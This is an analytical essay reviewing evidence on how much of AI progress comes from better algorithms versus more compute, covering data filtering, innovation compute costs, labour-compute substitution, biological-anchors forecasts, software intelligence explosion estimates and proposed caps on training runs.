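Repetition is probably part of the reason. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so a run of a billion tokens would repeat the same text about 70 times. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) describes a similar reversal in models trained on images and captions. Keeping the best 10–20% of examples worked better than keeping 40% on the smallest compute budget, but worse with 20 times as much training, because repetition had made the smaller selection less useful.

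The discarded text can also be useful. Mohri and colleagues mixed documents with shuffled words into the training data, and a 330-million-parameter network eventually did better on most of these mixtures than on the original data alone. They suggest that a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" together.

A filter is therefore most useful to a laboratory with more text than it has the compute to process. Mohri and colleagues project that, for all 240 trillion tokens, leaving the text unfiltered could beat a standard filter at around 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP. That is about 10,000 times the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that Forethought gives as today's scale, and the projection rests on samples of at most 10 billion tokens. Filters will probably stay useful for some years, but a gain measured with little compute may not hold with much more.

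### Amodei's estimate of 4× a year

In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI companies regularly find "compute multipliers", improvements that give the same result for less money. He estimated that many are worth about 1.2×, some about 2×, and a very few about 10×. He cited his team's earlier estimate of 1.68× a year, which matches Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, and guessed that the rate was now about 4× a year.

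Byrnes thinks 4× a year is much too high if it refers to algorithms. Seven years at that rate would give a gain of about 16,000×. He reads Amodei as implying at least 3,000×, and can't find enough improvements to explain even that. He suspects that Amodei counts some engineering twice.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips at 60% of their peak speed, equivalent to 6,000 chips at full speed. It buys another 10,000, but the larger cluster is harder to coordinate and utilisation falls to 40%, equivalent to 8,000 chips. Its engineers then get utilisation back to 60%, equivalent to 12,000. They have made the new cluster 1.5 times faster, but usable compute has only doubled since the start. Multiplying the 1.5× speedup by the 2× growth in chips would overstate the total gain as 3×.

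Judging by the published figures, this kind of work seems mostly to prevent losses. In a commenter's list of large training runs from 2019 to 2025, utilisation stayed between 30% and 55% while the clusters grew enormously. Byrnes also suspects that the savings from adapting training to chips with faster low-precision arithmetic are counted twice, because they already appear as better hardware.

In Amodei's defence, the engineers' ideas did matter in the example above, because without the engineers the extra chips would have added the equivalent of only 2,000 chips instead of 6,000. Just before giving his own figure, Amodei also wrote that the 1.68× left out efficiency and hardware, so his 4× probably includes them. If so, counting better chips is a mistake only when someone multiplies the 4× by a measure of compute that already reflects those chips. The problem with utilisation remains, because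 spending twice as much on chips still only doubled usable compute.

Amodei was also estimating the current rate, not an average over seven years. Commenters suggested that progress may have sped up as companies hired more researchers. Byrnes doubts it sped up much, since the easiest improvements were presumably available earlier. Ho thinks the published estimates support a rate like Amodei's. His own guess of 10× a year is higher, but it includes data and post-training. Amodei can also see unpublished results, while Byrnes says he has no experience training language models.

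4× a year is a plausible estimate of how fast one leading company cuts the cost of a given result, but it is much harder to defend as an estimate of how fast better algorithms alone reduce the operations needed.

### The three questions for data

Better text can improve results with the same training compute. In March 2026, nanochat's contributors switched to a dataset from Nvidia, and the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a speedup of nearly 1.4×. Distillation can also improve results with the same training compute, but only if someone else has already spent the compute to train the teacher model.

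Some of these improvements would have helped in 2019. OpenAI used far more compute for GPT-2 than nanochat needs, and could have collected more web pages or tried other simple filters. It couldn't have built FineWeb-Edu in the same way, because there was no model like Llama 3 to grade the pages, and some of the pages didn't exist yet. It could have paid experts to write solutions, but there is little evidence on how much a model as weak as GPT-2 would have learned from those solutions.

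Thinking of a rule for choosing text can take no compute, as with the Reddit links, but finding out which rule works best takes many training runs, and runs on small models can mislead. A researcher with only a 15-million-parameter network would have had no reason to suspect that the discarded text was worth keeping.

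## Whether ideas can be found without the compute to test them

Trend studies count only the compute used in final training runs, so they can't show whether anyone would have found a new method on slower machines. In the June 2023 discussion under johnswentworth's post, a commenter argued that this makes them a poor guide to what would happen if compute stopped growing, even though they are useful for forecasting while it keeps growing.

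### The argument that compute causes better methods

The commenter called these studies "time-travel" comparisons because they in effect send a later method back to an earlier machine. They count only how much faster better hardware runs the finished method. But faster computers also help researchers find methods, so the studies' estimate of compute's share of progress is "only a loose lower-bound".

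The commenter thought a shortage of compute would hold back research. Researchers would spend their time on hand-built refinements with no lasting value, which is Sutton's complaint about earlier AI research. They would do less of the trial and error that published papers leave out. Their tests would be so small that a good idea might convince nobody and go unread.

Assuming that half of all progress came from methods, and that finding methods didn't depend on hardware, leads to a result the commenter considered absurd. If computers had stopped improving in about 2011, when a new Nvidia graphics card had 3 gigabytes of memory, the field would still have advanced at half speed. By 2023 it would have reached the level of 2017, when DeepMind's Go program was beating every top professional. Something like GPT-4 would have followed about a decade later, trained on a fleet of 2011 graphics cards.

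It does seem absurd, but partly because training GPT-4 on 2011 cards would be enormously expensive even if researchers already had its complete design, which trend studies already take into account. That expense comes from the final run, so it bears on the earlier-budget question and not on discovery. The example is more convincing for the many smaller steps between AlexNet and GPT-4, which researchers found by running experiments on ever better chips.

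In another LessWrong discussion, about Erdil and Besiroglu's vision study, a commenter put the argument more strongly, writing that "'algorithmic' is just 'compute' in a trenchcoat". On this view, ideas are plentiful but researchers need compute to find out which are good, so progress in methods will stop soon after compute stops growing. The commenter's example was the ResNet, an image-recognition network with shortcut connections that let signals skip layers. According to the commenter, researchers had tried such connections by 1989 but couldn't make use of them.

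The economist Robin Hanson had suggested earlier that gains in hardware make gains in algorithms possible. This would help explain why the two have contributed similar amounts in fields as different as chess programs, SAT solvers and mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimisation used in planning and scheduling. Such similar rates of progress across several fields would be surprising if theorists found good ideas independently of hardware. But growth in funding and in the number of researchers could also have driven both kinds of gains.

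The lower-bound argument also applies in reverse. Compute helped researchers find better methods, but better methods also led developers to buy more compute, as in Hulten's argument about capital. Correcting the shares for only one of these effects would bias them.

### The reply that discovery uses small runs

The people who disagreed accepted that research needs experiments, but argued that it needs many small runs and few large ones. Researchers looking for a more efficient Transformer mostly train small networks and extrapolate from the results, so they generally know how well a method will work before anyone tries it in a large run. A ban on training runs larger than today's would therefore hardly affect the search for methods, especially if chips kept getting cheaper.

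The two sides could both be right, because they were mostly describing different situations. One assumed that the total supply of compute stops growing, and the other that only the largest single run does. A laboratory with 10,000 chips could comply with a limit on the size of a run by doing a thousand small experiments at once, but that wouldn't get around a shortage of chips. Another commenter suggested a tax that would cancel out any improvement in the price of AI hardware, which would make small experiments more expensive too.

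Josephson points out that experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s are small next to GPT-4's training run, but enormous compared with what independent researchers can afford or what leading laboratories had a few years ago. Researchers may also need enough compute for many attempts. One participant in the 2023 discussion recalled that DeepMind had tried about 17 configurations of AlphaGo before one worked, and doubted that the team would have run the experiment if each had cost twice as much.

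Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, argued in 2025 that researchers found the field's major ideas on modest hardware. AlexNet is a good example, since it was trained on two gaming graphics cards. But a few famous cases can't show what is typical, and people who think finding ideas takes a lot of compute can cite other cases, such as Chinchilla.

### What 36 innovations cost to develop

Barnett (2025) studied this more systematically in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, including those carried over from earlier models in the same families. They include changes in network design, ways of preparing text, and ways of spreading a training run over many chips. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced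 it. He also recorded the combined speed of the hardware where the paper gave enough detail.

| Innovation | Year | Compute in the original experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Rotary embedding, a way of marking token positions | 2021 | 1 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
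| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Training a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

The Transformer's inventors ran all their experiments on one machine with eight GPUs. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could repeat them in a little over a day.

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these nine do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so their inventors could check them without training a whole model. But these innovations often needed a lot of hardware. One of the nine is a method of dividing a training run among chips, which its inventors tested on equipment about as fast as 480 H100s.

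Among the other 27 innovations, the compute used for experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware speed grew about 2.1-fold. Barnett summarises both in the abstract as doubling each year. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

Barnett also estimates that about half of the innovations could still have been developed under a legal cap on compute equal to either GPT-2's training compute or eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries. But if the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that needs training runs will take about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might then slow progress, even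 though they would be a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used for the largest models of 2025.

The finding about GPT-2 depends heavily on the nine innovations that needed a negligible number of operations. GPT-2's training took somewhat more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Under a cap of exactly 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, 18 of the 36 innovations pass, including all nine of these. Only nine of the 27 that needed substantial training runs pass.

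The hardware result is also incomplete, because Barnett had no hardware figure for 13 of the innovations, including nine of the eleven that used the most compute. Eight H100s could still have run those experiments, but slowly. At 40% of peak speed, they would take about a year to perform 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A determined team might accept that wait for one very promising idea but not for dozens of uncertain ones.

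Counting innovations also treats them as equally important. Gundlach and colleagues credited most of the gain they measured to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. A cap at GPT-2's compute would have allowed the Transformer's experiments many times over, but Chinchilla's used roughly 50 to 100 times as much compute as the cap. Weighting the innovations by value still doesn't clearly make compute look more necessary, because the most valuable one, the Transformer, was among those that needed the least compute. Porian and colleagues later reproduced the Chinchilla result with small networks, so a cap might only have delayed it.

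Barnett counted only the experiments reported in each successful paper, not the failed trials. If every success took 17 attempts of equal size, as in the story about AlphaGo, a cap of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP would have allowed 13 of the 36 innovations instead of 18. If it took 100 attempts, the number would fall to 11. The number falls slowly because the compute required varies so much between innovations, and because nine of them would need almost none even with 100 attempts.

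Earlier research is harder to account for. The Transformer's 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP excludes all the previous experiments with attention, and nobody can say how much of the compute for those experiments should count towards the Transformer. However, researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to limit their use of compute, so they used more than the minimum they needed. Barnett notes that under a cap they would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for different kinds of ideas.

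### Finding an idea and confirming it

Barnett's figures are good evidence that researchers can often find a useful method with little compute, but much weaker evidence of how much compute it takes to confirm that the method works at the scale where it matters. His figures cover the paper that introduced each idea, and only some of those papers included large tests. The figure for Chinchilla is less than a fifth of the compute used to train Chinchilla, so it evidently excludes the training run that confirmed the scaling law on a large model.

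Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", which suggests that ideas need to be confirmed in large runs. Epoch AI quotes him to support the idea that experiments are a bottleneck. The remark includes no figures, so we can't tell from it how many ideas fail in this way or how large a run it takes to expose them.

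A list of successful methods can't include these failures. Suppose 100 ideas look good in tests that take 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP each, and a laboratory retests them all at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP each and finds that only ten still help. The small tests take 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in total and the large ones take 10<sup>24</sup>. A historian who studied the ten survivors would correctly report that researchers had found each of them with 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, even though 99% of the compute went into learning which ten to keep.

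The laboratory could avoid most of that expense if small runs predicted large ones well enough. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from runs with at most a thousandth of its compute. The Transformer's inventors tested it at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and it has remained useful up to the roughly 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of today's largest runs. That would have been extraordinary luck if an idea could be trusted only after a test near full scale.

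But predicting how a familiar method will scale is easier than choosing among new ones. Forethought notes that a scale-dependent method needs tests at many scales. In practice, nobody knows in advance which methods are scale-dependent. Even with tests at many scales, a small error in the slope of a scaling trend becomes a large error in the prediction over several orders of magnitude, as happened when the LSTM was compared with the Transformer.

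Some ideas, such as reasoning training, need a strong model, and running more small experiments can't replace a larger one. Epoch AI thinks this is probably also true of using human feedback to improve a model's answers.

### What laboratories spend on experiments

Laboratories use far more compute for research than for training the models they release. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Other studies they cite found similar proportions at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. If the OpenAI estimate is right, a study that counts only final runs leaves out nine tenths of the compute OpenAI used to develop its models.

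This supports the view that progress in methods uses a lot of compute, but it doesn't settle the argument about large and small runs. The other 90% covers all training that didn't directly produce a public product's weights, which could be thousands of small trials, a few large tests, or big models the company decided not to release. Cunningham and colleagues say the mix isn't clear. The figures also describe what companies chose to buy when they could get chips, and a company with fewer chips might have found many of the same methods.

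Spending can still indicate the value of a little more compute. If a company divides its research budget to make as much progress as possible, a 1% increase in an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of the budget. For example, a company that spends 60% of its research budget on experiment compute would lose about 6% of its research effort if it had 10% less of that compute and the same staff. This works only for small changes. The effect of a tenfold cut would depend on how far researchers can make up for missing experiments.

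### Can more researchers replace experiments?

Even without more compute, researchers with more time can design experiments better, discard weak ideas before testing them and learn more from small runs. But at some point they may have plenty of good ideas and no way to tell which ones work. Whether they reach that point matters especially for claims about runaway software progress, in which the supply of AI researchers grows while the number of chips stays fixed.

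Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily compute and labour can replace each other. It is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and more of one can largely make up for a lack of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the result. If σ is zero, they work only in fixed proportions.

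Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used a standard formula in which research effort F depends on research compute K and labour L:

F = [γK<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ)L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

Here γ is the weight on compute. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, where F becomes K<sup>γ</sup>L<sup>1−γ</sup>. With equal weights and fixed compute, extra labour raises research effort as follows.

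| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | 266× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research effort. A moderate difference in σ therefore has little effect when a company hires a few more people, but a very large one if labour becomes a thousand times more abundant.

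Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. They got 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute appear to be good substitutes.

They then tried a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models, instead of raw compute:

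E = x × research compute / training compute

The factor x accounts for learning from smaller runs. If a test with a thousandth of the full compute is as informative as a full-sized one, x is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

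The same events can support both results. For example, a hypothetical company's research compute and largest training run might both grow 100-fold over some years, while its staff grows 2.8-fold and compute becomes four times cheaper relative to wages.

- Measured in raw compute, each employee has 36 times as much of something that has become four times cheaper. The company has responded very strongly to the price, and σ comes out at about 2.6.
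- Measured in near-frontier experiments, each one needs 100 times the compute at a quarter of the price, so it has become 25 times more expensive. The company still runs as many as before, and the number per employee has fallen only to 36% of its earlier level. It has hardly responded to the price, and σ comes out at about 0.3.

The choice between these versions is close to the original disagreement on LessWrong. Raw compute is the better measure if researchers can keep doing useful experiments at the same small size as models grow, but if every generation of models requires larger tests, it is better to count near-frontier experiments. So the raw-compute version suits finding ideas, and the frontier version suits confirming them. We can't tell from the data which kind of work holds research back.

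The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one for each company and year. Their staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees, and they estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. Based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, they also assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. The Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies nine times as much for research as for final runs, a ratio 27 times as high, though the two may define research differently.

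Getting the ratio wrong by the same factor every year wouldn't affect either estimate of σ. But assuming that the ratio never changed is a serious problem for the frontier version, because it means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed either. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". They calculated research compute directly from training compute and then controlled for training compute, so the regression only measures how staff numbers moved with prices and the size of training runs, and provides no independent information about experiments.

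Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical model of AI research, says that a shortage of experiment compute could hold back progress but leaves the problem to future research.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress, though they recognise this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone would add little but doubling both would add a great deal, researchers and compute are complements. Managers could be wrong, but they have seen the failed experiments that outsiders can't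 count.

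## What forecasts assume about the split

Anyone who predicts AI progress from growth in compute also has to assume a rate of progress for methods. Forecasters usually enter this rate as a separate number that doesn't change with compute. If progress in methods partly depends on compute, such a forecast can be badly wrong once growth in compute slows, even if it was roughly right while both were growing.

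### Falling requirements in the biological-anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra's biological-anchors report, written in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates when someone could first train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra began with how much computing a human brain does. She then estimated how much compute current methods would need to train a neural network that does as much computing as the brain. She lowered that requirement over time to allow for better methods, and worked out when developers could afford it. She repeated this with several other biological starting points, and her central date was around 2050.

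To estimate how fast the compute needed to train a transformative model would fall, Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for AlexNet, or about 1.7× a year. She chose a slower rate, with a halving every two to three years, or about 1.3× a year. One reason was that researchers could work directly on a narrow task with a clear benchmark, such as classifying photographs. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so any reduction in the compute it needed would have to carry over from other work. She also thought that halving the requirement might take progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement.

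These concerns were reasonable but didn't imply any particular number. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" and that she had spent less time on this input than on her other main ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method in 2021. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue, starts with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988, Moravec had estimated that a brain performs about 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, so he expected human-level AI around then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow. Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on three things, of which Moravec could extrapolate only the first: how much compute is available, how fast people learn to build minds, and how much compute building one takes at each level of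 knowledge.

Yudkowsky didn't think the brain could supply the missing number, because brains and AI systems use computation so differently. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. He expected such estimates to be too high, since people keep finding methods that need less computation and rarely lose them. An earlier forecaster had counted the roughly 10<sup>43</sup> operations that evolution used to produce the human brain. Training a neural network turned out to take far less computation than repeating evolution, and Yudkowsky said he had found the figure absurd without foreseeing which more efficient approach would be used instead.

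Cotra allowed for growing knowledge through the falling requirement, so she and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether a steady percentage can represent that growth. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, mostly agrees with Cotra on this point. It argues that progress since 2020 has been fairly smooth and measurable as a multiple of compute, with no change as fundamental as Yudkowsky seemed to expect. But it concludes that her dates were too late, as Yudkowsky had said.

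### Where the forecast went wrong

The review relies on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked the growth rates in such forecasts against later data from Epoch AI. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in his 2023 extension of her model, had in effect expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, but Crox put the growth at 10.7×. Their biggest error was in methods, where they assumed a gain of 1.3× a year and Epoch AI estimated 3×.

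The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the increase the forecast had to cover, according to the review.

| Gain from methods per year | Growth in training compute per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (assumed) | 2.8× (assumed) | 22 |
| 1.3× | 3.6× (later data) | 18 |
| 3× (later data) | 2.8× | 13 |
| 3× | 3.6× | 12 |

These dates show why one input mattered so much, though they aren't the model's own, because Cotra spread her probability over many possible requirements. Correcting the rate of progress in methods removes most of the difference, while correcting the growth in compute removes less than half. When Crox reran Davidson's model with the newer rates, its estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, moved from 2043 to 2030. Nobody can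 check that date yet, and Astral Codex Ten's remark that it matches current opinion is weak support.

According to the review, the rate was low because AlexNet was too easy a target. Erdil and Besiroglu's results only partly support this, since they found similar rates for most targets and much faster progress only at the limit of what anyone could achieve. Cotra's adjustment also contributed to the error. If she had used Hernandez and Brown's 1.7× unchanged, the 22 years in the first row would have been 18. The rest of the error came from the gap between Hernandez and Brown's rate for images and the later estimate of 3×, which is very uncertain.

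Two years after Cotra's report appeared, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticized it for using a single rate instead of a range, which might have shown how much depended on this number. He also guessed that methods would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. Her published forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median.

The table shares the forecast's main assumption, that one rate can change without affecting the other. If part of the 3× came from running the Transformer with more and more compute, slower growth in compute would have made it less than 3×, and the combination of rates in the third row couldn't have occurred. Part of Cotra's error about methods would then be an error about compute.

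Later models have only partly dealt with this. In Davidson's 2023 version, progress in both methods and hardware depends on research spending. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of how AI automation affects the economy, investment also pays for better chips and methods. But *GATE* reduces progress in methods to a single dimension and can't represent gains that vary with the scale of compute, which its description lists as a limitation.

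### Three years without more compute

Suppose training compute stops growing for three years, because of a chip shortage or an international agreement. How much would better methods add in that time? Forethought's two totals for 2017 to 2025, from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, support very different answers. Spread over eight years, the 21,400× gain on developers' actual budgets and the 155× gain at a fixed 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP give:

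- 21,400<sup>1/8</sup> ≈ 3.5× a year, or about 42× in three years
- 155<sup>1/8</sup> ≈ 1.9× a year, or about 7× in three years

A forecaster who applies the first rate from a trend study to the pause would therefore expect six times as much progress as one who applies the second.

Even 7× may be too high, because most of the 155× comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Forethought puts that switch at about 91× at the compute used for the first Transformers. Dividing it out leaves about 1.7× for everything else over eight years, which is about 7% a year, or 1.2× in three years. So the 7× estimate in effect assumes that researchers will keep finding something as good as the Transformer about once every eight years. They may, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

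There is also a reason to expect more than 7×. A pause today would hold compute near 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP rather than 10<sup>18</sup>, and a new method can bring a far larger gain when compute is large. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, a developer with a constant 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP who started with LSTMs and the old rule for dividing compute would have gained about 20,000× by adopting the two big discoveries. A pause stops existing methods from becoming more valuable, but it doesn't reduce the gain from a new method at the scale already reached. It is hard to predict how many new methods people would find.

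The same uncertainty affects forecasts of METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI systems can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines the effect of slower compute growth. Epoch AI's review lists the paper's estimate of progress in methods as 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 2× to 40×.

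That range can be used to estimate how much progress would slow if training compute stopped growing. The estimate assumes that each tenfold rise in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, and that training compute has been growing 4.5× a year. If better methods raise effective compute by 3× a year, they supply 42% of its growth on a logarithmic scale. With training compute flat, a time horizon that had been doubling every six months would then double every 14 months. It would double every 19 months if methods contributed 2× a year, and every eight if they contributed 40×. These figures also assume that methods keep improving at their old rate. If that rate depends on growth in compute, the slowdown would be worse.

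### Returns to research

The assumption matters most for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of hardware. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this possibility in a 2025 report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The central quantity is the return to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort ever spent doubles. If efficiency quadruples, for example, the return is 2.

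A return of 1 is the threshold in the simplest model. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research they can do on the same chips. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

| Return to research | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
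| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

With a return of 0.5, the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the research workforce, so progress slows. With a return of 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about 41 months. Physical limits would end the process well before that, but even a few doublings would be a dramatic change.

Published estimates of the return fall on both sides of 1. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho describes two corrections that push in opposite directions. The first, which he credits to Eth and Davidson, is to the assumed rate at which methods improve. The estimates use 3× a year, but Ho guesses 10×. If he is right, the same researchers produced more progress, so each unit of research was more productive than the estimates imply.

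When growth is steady, the return equals the logarithmic growth rate of methods divided by that of research effort. If research effort triples each year, the return is 1 when methods improve 3× a year and ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 when they improve 10× a year. This correction roughly doubles the estimate, which is less than the several-fold increase Ho expected but enough to change the result from steady to explosive growth.

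Ho's second correction is that some of this progress, which the models attribute to researchers, came from growth in training compute. If we again assume that research effort triples each year, Forethought's figure of a 3.5× gain per year implies a return of 1.1, while the 1.9× gain that remains on a fixed small budget implies 0.6. The same experiments can therefore put the return above or below the threshold, depending on whether the forecaster counts gains that came from larger budgets.

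Ho sees some ways around this limit. AI researchers might find methods that work very well at existing scales, or many methods that bring large gains at any scale. Better data might also be enough, for example if AI systems could build better practice environments for reinforcement learning. He suspects the first two are hard, since people would otherwise have found such methods already, but he accepts that this may not apply to researchers much more capable than people. He thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before studying the question, but still gives about a 15% chance to software becoming 100,000 times more efficient in a single year.

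### Fifteen per cent against nine

Cunningham and colleagues published a calibration in September 2026 that doesn't require AI to do all the research. They ask whether AI already helps enough for progress to speed up without more people or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This is a weaker condition than an explosion that would reach infinity in finite time. In their model it happens if

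(return to research) × (extra research per point of capability) × (points gained from better methods) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They set the return to research at 1 because they assume that methods and research effort both grow 3× a year. Comparing index scores with training compute gives about 6.5 for the last term, so 1% better methods add 0.065 points to the index. The loop sustains itself if those 0.065 points increase research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per full point.

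They then roughly estimate what a point adds now. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. In a survey for the system card of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, short of the 15% threshold, which would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

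Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which strengthens the case that there is a shortfall. But they also think each point now adds more than it used to, so an average over the whole period may understate the current value. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold depends heavily on the rate for methods. The table changes only that rate and leaves their other values as they are.

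| Gain from methods per year | Implied return to research | Extra research needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9× (fixed budget of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP) | 0.6 | 27% |
| 3× (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10× (Ho's guess) | 2.1 | 7% |

The 9% estimate is already above the threshold with Ho's rate, but only a third of the threshold with the fixed-budget rate. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, because Ho's guess covers post-training and data while the fixed-budget figure covers only pretraining. Still, the finding that AI has not yet reached self-sustaining acceleration depends on which rate is used, and the evidence can't show which is right.

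Scale dependence also affects the last term. The 6.5 comes from models trained on different amounts of compute, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to better methods by assuming that a better method has exactly the same effect as more compute. They acknowledge that the LSTM experiments are evidence against this assumption, but their calibration doesn't account for that evidence. Ho knew of no earlier model of the explosion that counted growth in training compute as a source of progress in methods, so the forecasts still omit the feature that seems most likely to change their results.

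Separate evidence suggests that AI agents doing research may soon run out of easy improvements. In a METR test on the nanoGPT speedrun, AI agents found speedups cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 per 1% speedup, and their returns fell much more slowly. But the test covers one small optimisation problem, and more capable agents might do better.

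### Limits on training runs

Governments could try to slow AI by capping the compute in any one training run. Such a cap would be more effective if most of the gains require larger runs, because it would then limit progress in methods as well as the use of hardware. If ideas arrive regardless of compute, developers could still do more each year within the same limit.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposed treaty discussed by Forethought, would cap training runs at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Its drafters note that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained at the cap would match today's largest runs, which use about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, in just over four years. The drafters therefore also want to restrict research on algorithms, a measure they call "controversial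 and normally a bad idea".

At 1.9× a year, the same model would take about seven years to catch up. If researchers found nothing else like the Transformer and methods improved only 7% a year, it would take about 70 years. Forethought concludes that a cap would work better than its supporters have estimated, and that the case for restricting research is weaker. The direction of the argument is sound, but the seven and 70 years are illustrations rather than predictions, because these rates come from compute budgets much smaller than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

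Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a long cap might also push researchers towards methods suited to small runs, and many of the useful methods in Barnett's survey needed only modest experiments. Progress under a cap could then be slow at first and speed up later, which a fixed yearly rate can't represent.

Whether slow progress is good enough depends on what the cap is meant to prevent. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares developers on a constant budget with developers whose spending grows exponentially, while both benefit from the same better methods and chips. The constant-budget developers eventually almost catch up if performance has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, but the gap usually remains if it has none, as with the length of task a model can complete. A cap would leave compliant developers in a similar position to those on a constant budget.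 It might keep them permanently behind where they would otherwise have been, yet only delay them in reaching a specific dangerous capability. Scale dependence would lengthen the delay, because methods would improve less for capped developers than for those with growing budgets.

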